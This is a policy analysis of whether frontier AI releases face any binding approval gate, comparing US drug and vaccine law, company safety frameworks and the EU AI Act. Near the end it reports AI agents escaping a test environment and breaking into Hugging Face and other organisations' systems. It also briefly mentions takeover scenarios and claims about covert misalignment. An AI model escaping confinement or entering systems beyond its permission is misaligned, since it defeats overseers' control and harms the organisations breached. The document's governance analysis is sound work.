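# Whether any binding approval requirement for frontier AI models exists to be suspended

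## What counts as a binding gate, and what is a waiver?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them, and laws that single them out usually do so by the computing power used to train them. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million each and, from the trend at the time, projected a billion-dollar training run by 2027.

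A company that has trained such a model can release it, which means making it available to people outside the company. It may publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model. More often it keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model on its servers through an API. The company can also use the model internally, for instance to write software or do research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

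Many people have proposed that a government body should examine a frontier model before its release. Some takeover scenarios (published narratives of how AI systems might escape or displace human control) assume that an emergency leads a government to waive such an approval. A government can waive an approval only if a law requires one. Whether any country had such a law in 2025 and 2026 depends a good deal on what counts as an approval.

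### Gates, duties, powers and promises

A binding gate is a legal rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until someone else has approved it. A transparency duty is weaker because it requires the developer to publish or report something, such as test results or a safety policy, but not to get approval before release. A power to withdraw lets a government restrict or recall a model after its release. A voluntary promise is a commitment the developer chooses to make, for example to test for dangerous capabilities and hold a model back if the tests go badly.

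Gates, transparency duties, withdrawal powers and voluntary promises are easy to confuse, because any of them can end with a model arriving late or disappearing from the market. They differ in what a government would achieve by suspending them. Suspending a gate makes a previously unlawful release lawful. Suspending a transparency duty leaves regulators and the public knowing less, but the developer could have released the model anyway. A power to withdraw a model doesn't need to be suspended, because the officials who hold it can choose not to use it. A voluntary promise can be dropped by the company that made it, and the government has nothing to waive. An emergency waiver can therefore be the decisive event only where there was a gate.

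The history of American drug law shows why a binding gate matters. Before 1938, according to Smith's *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, a distributor could sell a new drug across state lines without getting approval from any federal agency or even contacting one. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated and misbranded drugs only once they were on the market. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Salvador recounts that the company's own laboratory cleared it after checking flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments. They recovered what was left, but by then more than 100 people had died. The only check before sale had been the company's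 own, and the government could act only afterwards. Congress created a gate before sale in 1938.

### Approval regulation

Writers on AI policy call a regime built around a gate "approval regulation". Salvador defines it as a scheme where a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The standard examples are the FDA's approval of drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types.

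Salvador's proposal for AI follows the aircraft model and has more than one gate. A developer that plans to train a model above a large threshold of computing power first needs a training authorisation. To get it, the developer must describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's capabilities will grow and show that agreed security measures are in place. While training runs under monitoring, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements for lawful deployment and a plan of experiments to meet each one. The developer then runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results. If the results meet the requirements, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

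Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish gates before training, before publication of the weights, and before customers get API access. They also cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a regulatory model, because a reactor's builder needs one permit to construct and a separate licence to operate. A law that covers published weights may leave API access unrestricted, and one that covers both may still let the company run the model internally. Salvador names unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, as the first of five major difficulties for an approval scheme.

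Both works are proposals without legal force. Mark and Scher argue that a US agency could run such a scheme only if Congress passed new legislation, and they worry that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI development. They also say that emergency powers might allow a government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, which is the opposite of the role those powers play in the takeover scenarios.

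### The five-part test

Whether a given rule is a gate, and whether anyone can suspend it, comes down to five questions.

1. **Who must act before release?** With a gate it is someone other than the developer, usually a regulator, though a law could give the task to an outside auditor.
2. **Is release unlawful without that act?** If the developer may lawfully go ahead while the review is unfinished, or after it has gone badly, the review is only advice.
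3. **What happens if the reviewer is late?** Either the product waits, or silence counts as consent.
4. **What is the penalty for releasing anyway?**
5. **Who may waive the requirement, and on what grounds?**

In drug law, Congress has answered the third question both ways. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. A rule of that kind is about the weakest that still counts as a gate, because release is unlawful for 60 days but the reviewer must act to prevent it after that.

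Because of this weakness, thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it despite heavy pressure from the company, because the clinical evidence was thin and there were hardly any data on long-term toxicity. If the FDA had not responded within the review period, the company could have sold the drug lawfully. Foreign health officials later linked it to thousands of severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default, and new drugs have since needed the FDA's affirmative approval. The older default still applies in smaller matters. For example, if a company asks the FDA whether its product is a drug or a device and the agency does not answer within 60 days, the company's own recommendation stands.

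The thalidomide case also shows how a product can get around a gate. The FDA never approved the drug, but the company had distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge. The FDA found 17 resulting cases of birth defects in the United States.

A waiver is a decision by an authorised body that someone need not meet a requirement in a given case or for a given period. It makes a particular release lawful while the requirement remains in force for everyone else. Repeal, by contrast, removes the requirement for everybody. A statutory exemption is also different because the legislature writes it into the law beforehand, as it did with the exemption that lets researchers ship an unlicensed vaccine for a clinical trial. Under non-enforcement, an official chooses not to act on a breach, but the breach is still unlawful and a later official may decide to enforce the requirement.

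### A gate and its waiver: vaccines in the United States

US vaccine law contains both an approval requirement and a separate power to withdraw products. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products*, nobody may put a vaccine into interstate commerce unless a licence for it is in effect. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, grants the licence once the applicant has demonstrated that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the factory meets standards designed to keep it so. Anyone who sells without a licence faces a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both. Although the fine is trivial for a drug company, the prison term is a serious penalty. Under the same section, the Secretary must order the recall of any batch of a licensed product that presents an imminent or substantial hazard. A company that defies the order risks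 a civil penalty of up to $100,000 a day, a figure that rises with inflation. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* similarly prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug without an effective approval.

The waiver is the emergency use authorisation, and its terms are in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. It opens in two steps. First an official has to find a ground, and there are four:

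- the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that there is a domestic emergency with a heightened risk of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack;
- the Secretary of Defense determines that there is a military emergency with a heightened risk of such an attack on US forces, or of attack with certain other life-threatening agents;
- the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that there is a public health emergency that affects national security or the health and security of US citizens abroad;
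- the government identifies a "material threat" sufficient to affect the same interests.

For the first three, a "significant potential" for the emergency is enough. On that basis, the health secretary may then declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. The declaration allows the FDA to consider products one at a time, but does not itself put any product on the market. A single declaration can support many authorisations.

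For each product, the FDA must then conclude that the agent in question can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that the product "may be effective" against it, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. Ordinary drug approval has since 1962 required substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA explains in *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) that "may be effective" requires a lower level of evidence, which the agency weighs case by case. The FDA adds in the same guidance that it can issue an authorisation before an emergency begins, so that a product is ready when it does.

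Congress requires the FDA to set conditions on emergency authorisations, as far as circumstances allow, covering the reporting of adverse events, record-keeping and telling patients that they may refuse the product. The FDA must also publish each authorisation with its reasons. If an authorisation for an unapproved product lasts more than a year, the Secretary must explain to the manufacturer in writing what still prevents full approval. Selling in violation of the emergency section is unlawful under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*, so a waiver replaces one set of legal requirements with another. However, the U.S. Code commits these decisions to "agency discretion", a phrase that in American administrative law generally leaves courts little room to review them. An authorisation also permits a manufacturer to release a product without requiring it to.

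The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine went through the whole sequence. The FDA's letter of authorisation to Pfizer (2020) records that the health secretary determined on 4 February 2020 that there was a public health emergency, and issued the declaration for drugs and biological products on 27 March. More than eight months passed before there was a vaccine to authorise. Pfizer and BioNTech submitted their request about three weeks before the decision, according to Mezher's *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (2020). The agency's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

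The evidence, from a randomised trial with about 44,000 participants, was much stronger than "may be effective" might suggest. Among participants without signs of earlier infection, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19 from a week after the second dose onwards. The FDA put the vaccine's effectiveness at 95%. Follow-up was short, however, with a median of two months after the second dose for safety. The FDA described the vaccine in the letter as "an investigational vaccine not licensed for any indication" and authorised it although it did not meet certain requirements of federal law. Congress had also allowed the agency to relax the rules on manufacturing practice, but here the FDA kept them and required monthly safety reports from Pfizer.

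The authorisation lasted over four and a half years, until 27 August 2025, although by then it covered only children from six months through eleven years of age. In the revocation letter, FDA (2025) explained that licensed vaccines now existed for some people in that age group and that widespread immunity had made severe illness rarer, and stated that safety concerns were not the basis of the decision. The agency had given notice on 11 July, and Pfizer objected on 28 July that revocation would disrupt part-finished courses of vaccination, leave a single supplier for the youngest children and take away a lower-dose option. The FDA answered and rejected each objection in a memorandum. From 27 August the product that Pfizer had supplied under the waiver needed a licence again like any other vaccine. Comirnaty, the company's licensed version, stayed on sale under its licence for people of 65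 and over and for those from 5 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk.

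## Do developers' own safety policies stop a release?

An AI developer can voluntarily examine a product and hold it back if the results are bad, as the FDA does by law. By 2025 twelve companies had published policies on how they would do this, generally called safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework.

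### From threshold to signature

Under a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it or comes close. Someone at the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds:

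- help with known chemical or biological weapons;
- help with novel weapons of the same kind;
- the opportunity and ability to carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, such as inside an AI company;
- the automation of research, with AI research as the main concern for now.

A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such models. These include classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers), rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

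Anthropic does not list the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about them and asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The company publishes its arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) on a series of claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also claims that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive but undetected misalignment. Accepting or rejecting such claims requires judgment because no test result settles them.

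At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models. After approving a Risk Report, the two inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. They have 30 days to comment and may criticise Anthropic in public, but approval does not depend on their comments.

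OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High level and a Critical level for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In a separate document published in May on how it meets Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

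Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, a governance body within the company decides whether the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, is good enough for general release.

### The Seoul promise

Many of these frameworks go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments had no enforcement mechanism.

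Companies have largely kept their promise to publish safety frameworks, with twelve now published, but have done less well on their promise to hold a model back. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has kept the Seoul promise.

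The study came from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers turned established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

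Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Some companies were therefore already using much stronger arrangements for checking decisions than the typical company. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

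The percentages call for some caution because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also scored what companies had written without checking what the companies did, and gave more weight to whether a commitment was present than to how good it was. Anthropic's top score is also out of date, since the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The finding about discretionary wording matters more here than the totals because it concerns the point at which a framework would have to stop a release.

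### How a company can release itself

Before that rewrite, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures in place to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". A footnote said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

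By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed one of that policy's thresholds. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026). It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with version 3.0.

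Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that global risk depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

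In place of the pledge, Anthropic has two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
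- **All the competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The pressure to release is greatest in that situation, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for the change. But the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

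The phrase "highly capable" refers to the threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

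On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. It said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Even if a later model clearly does, the commitment to delay will apply only if Anthropic has evidence of a real lead. Such evidence may be hard to find, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

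OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025, similar to the footnote in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

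The same update changed the rule for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Now OpenAI's leaders judge whether the safeguards on a more dangerous model are sufficient. Experts were split on the update as a whole. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

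A company can also change the rules without using any such clause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some revisions tightened it. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

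An earlier case shows how a missed requirement can lead to a looser one. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have been the better rule, but Anthropic itself changed the deadline it had missed.

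Neither Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 nor OpenAI's clause involves a government. In drug-law terms, Anthropic's change was a repeal, because it removed the old pledge for every future model. OpenAI's clause is closer to a waiver, since it would let the company lower a requirement for one area of capability without changing the rest of the framework.

### When companies have held models back

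Developers restricted or delayed several important models in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. It is less clear how much their frameworks influenced those decisions.

In April Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Amodei later said the model showed that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". However, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so the restriction seems to have come from the company's judgement at the time.

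GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, is a better example of a framework affecting a release. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and would give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities. Because Astra had crossed a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance, the public received a restricted version, but the framework did not prevent the release.

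Later that month OpenAI went further and halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the strongest case of restraint, since OpenAI gave up the release of a nearly ready model for safety reasons. The public account does not show that any threshold required the halt.

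On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the training delay a proactive step, and Mathur notes that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Since April Anthropic had said explicitly in its policy that it could pause even where none of its commitments required it to, and the November decision fits that description. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a delay always lowers the share price.

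Only one of the four decisions, the restriction on Astra's cyber functions, clearly matches the steps of a published framework. In the other three, the companies held back even though their written rules left them free to go ahead, and they could decide the other way next time.

### Can a company's own rule be a gate?

The best argument for counting these policies as gates is that named people inside the company must decide on a release, under some scrutiny. Anthropic must show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and provide a channel for anonymous complaints. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its own procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree if Anthropic would justify a risky release by pointing to its competitors. That is the most important case,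 and the Trust's agreement is the closest these policies come to requiring approval from someone other than the developer.

Breaking or rewriting a published policy also has consequences for the developer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust it in future. He does credit the company for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule in practice. Some American states go further and impose legal penalties on developers that breach their published frameworks. A defender of such policies could add that the 2026 delays were real, and that people worried about a dangerous model care more about whether it is released than about whose rule stops it.

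However, Anthropic can change its policy at any time. For that reason, Mowshowitz's second post, on the policy's details, calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says everything depends on trusting the company. The trust's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since only Anthropic's policy requires it and the board needs only to consult the trust before changing that policy. Amodei seems to think that company rules are not enough. According to Mathur, his November essay called for legislation that would let regulators block commercial releases when they judged the risks unacceptable.

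Under the five-part test, the case against counting developers' safety policies as a binding approval requirement is stronger. The people who must sign off before release belong to the developer or to bodies it created. Releasing a model without their signature would breach company policy, but the policy does not make the release unlawful. No release has to wait for a late outside reviewer, and the company may change the requirement whenever its board agrees. Massengill's own check of its sulfanilamide failed because the company had looked for the wrong things. Modern safety frameworks are far more serious and may stop a model that would otherwise have been released, but they are still voluntary.

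A government that wanted such a model released in an emergency could put pressure on the company. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's limits on military use of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those limits, which bar using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities, are separate from the rules on release. But Anthropic set them too, so Hegseth had to ask the company to change them.

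## Does EU law require approval before release?

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get consent from the European Commission, the EU's executive, before releasing a frontier model. It does turn part of what developers promise in their safety frameworks into legal duties. A company that offers a frontier model in the EU must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

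The EU AI Act requires a check before sale for AI systems with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. National authorities can waive that check in an emergency. But the check doesn't apply to the release of a frontier model, and EU legislators have postponed it until at least December 2027.

### From the computing threshold to release

The strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. It has systemic risk if its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

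The Act uses computing power as a stand-in for such capabilities. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model is presumed to fall into the category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the category, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

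Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, notes that companies plan large training runs and set aside the computing power in advance. The Commission may therefore hear of a model well before its release. But the developer only has to show in the notification that the model meets the threshold, and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

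A developer can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission must reject the argument if it finds it too weak, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk category. If the Commission has designated a model on other criteria, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. In both cases the Commission decides which duties apply to the model, and the developer may release it whatever the decision.

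*Article 55* contains the four main duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
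- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft.

The second duty matters most for a release. A developer that put a dangerous model on the market without adequate safeguards would break the law. In that sense EU law goes further than a company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. But the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and it may release the model on that basis, though the Commission can disagree afterwards.

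### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Article 55 gives little guidance on how much testing is enough. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

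Signatories of the safety and security chapter write a safety framework and then a Model Report for each model. In the report, a company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and documents its tests and safeguards. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can therefore deliver the report and release the model on the same day, which leaves the AI Office no time to read the report before release.

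A signatory can also submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report. The good-faith condition lets the AI Office decide only when the report is due. If it refused the extra time, the company would have to finish the report by the release date, but would still not need anyone's approval of the contents.

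The code's commitment on unacceptable risk is firmer. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures before proceeding, such as adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. The commitment resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. But as in the company frameworks, each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them.

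Officials and analysts describe the role of outside testers differently. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS notes that the Act doesn't mandate third-party evaluations, and Article 55 doesn't mention them. The requirement comes from the code, whose signatories are expected to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Even when outside evaluators take part, the company may release the model against their advice.

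A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means, "for assessment by the Commission". The Act doesn't make release wait for this assessment or give the Commission a deadline for it, so the assessment isn't an approval requirement. Signing affects how a company proves compliance, but Article 55 applies whether or not it signs.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

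The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers took effect. These powers range from requesting documents to taking a model off the market.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the developer must supply it. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

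If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API, or to its source code.

The strongest power is in *Article 93*. The Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

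A company that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limit applies to companies that breach the Act's other duties for these models, give the Commission misleading information or refuse it access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings, hear the company's reply and find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

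It is unclear whether the Commission could use these powers to stop a model before release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models "before release". Article 92 doesn't specify that timing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, and Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen said the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle. The Commission could also argue that a power to "restrict" a model's availability is of little use if officials must wait until the model has caused damage.

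Even if the broader reading is right, the Commission could intervene, but the developer would still not need its permission. Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a model in March and plans to release it in September. The company may go ahead if the Commission does nothing. It may also go ahead if the AI Office is still evaluating the model in September, though it risks a later order restricting the model. Even the American drug law of 1938 was stricter, because it imposed a 60-day wait.

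The Commission would have no approval requirement to waive if it wanted a model on the market quickly in an emergency. It could choose not to use its powers under Articles 92 and 93. The Act has no emergency procedure for setting aside the duties in Article 55, although it excludes AI used solely for defence or scientific research from its scope. The Commission's authority is also limited to the EU market, so a developer that dislikes its terms can release a model elsewhere.

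### Information requests and the threat of a recall

The Commission first used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler says the AI Office had been very cooperative before it sent them. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

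The requests came in two sets, according to Mondaq. In one, the AI Office asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

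Security incidents then put more pressure on the Commission. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

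On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the remarks from the news agency AFP and notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

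In October the Commission demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary answers insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of the Euronews (2026) report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Experts questioned whether the Act applies to tests of unreleased models, while a Commission official argued that it can if an escaped model affects the EU market. At that point the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

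The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she told reporters that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She added that information requests always come first and that a formal investigation was possible. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still led its enforcement news with the Commission's questions to the two companies.

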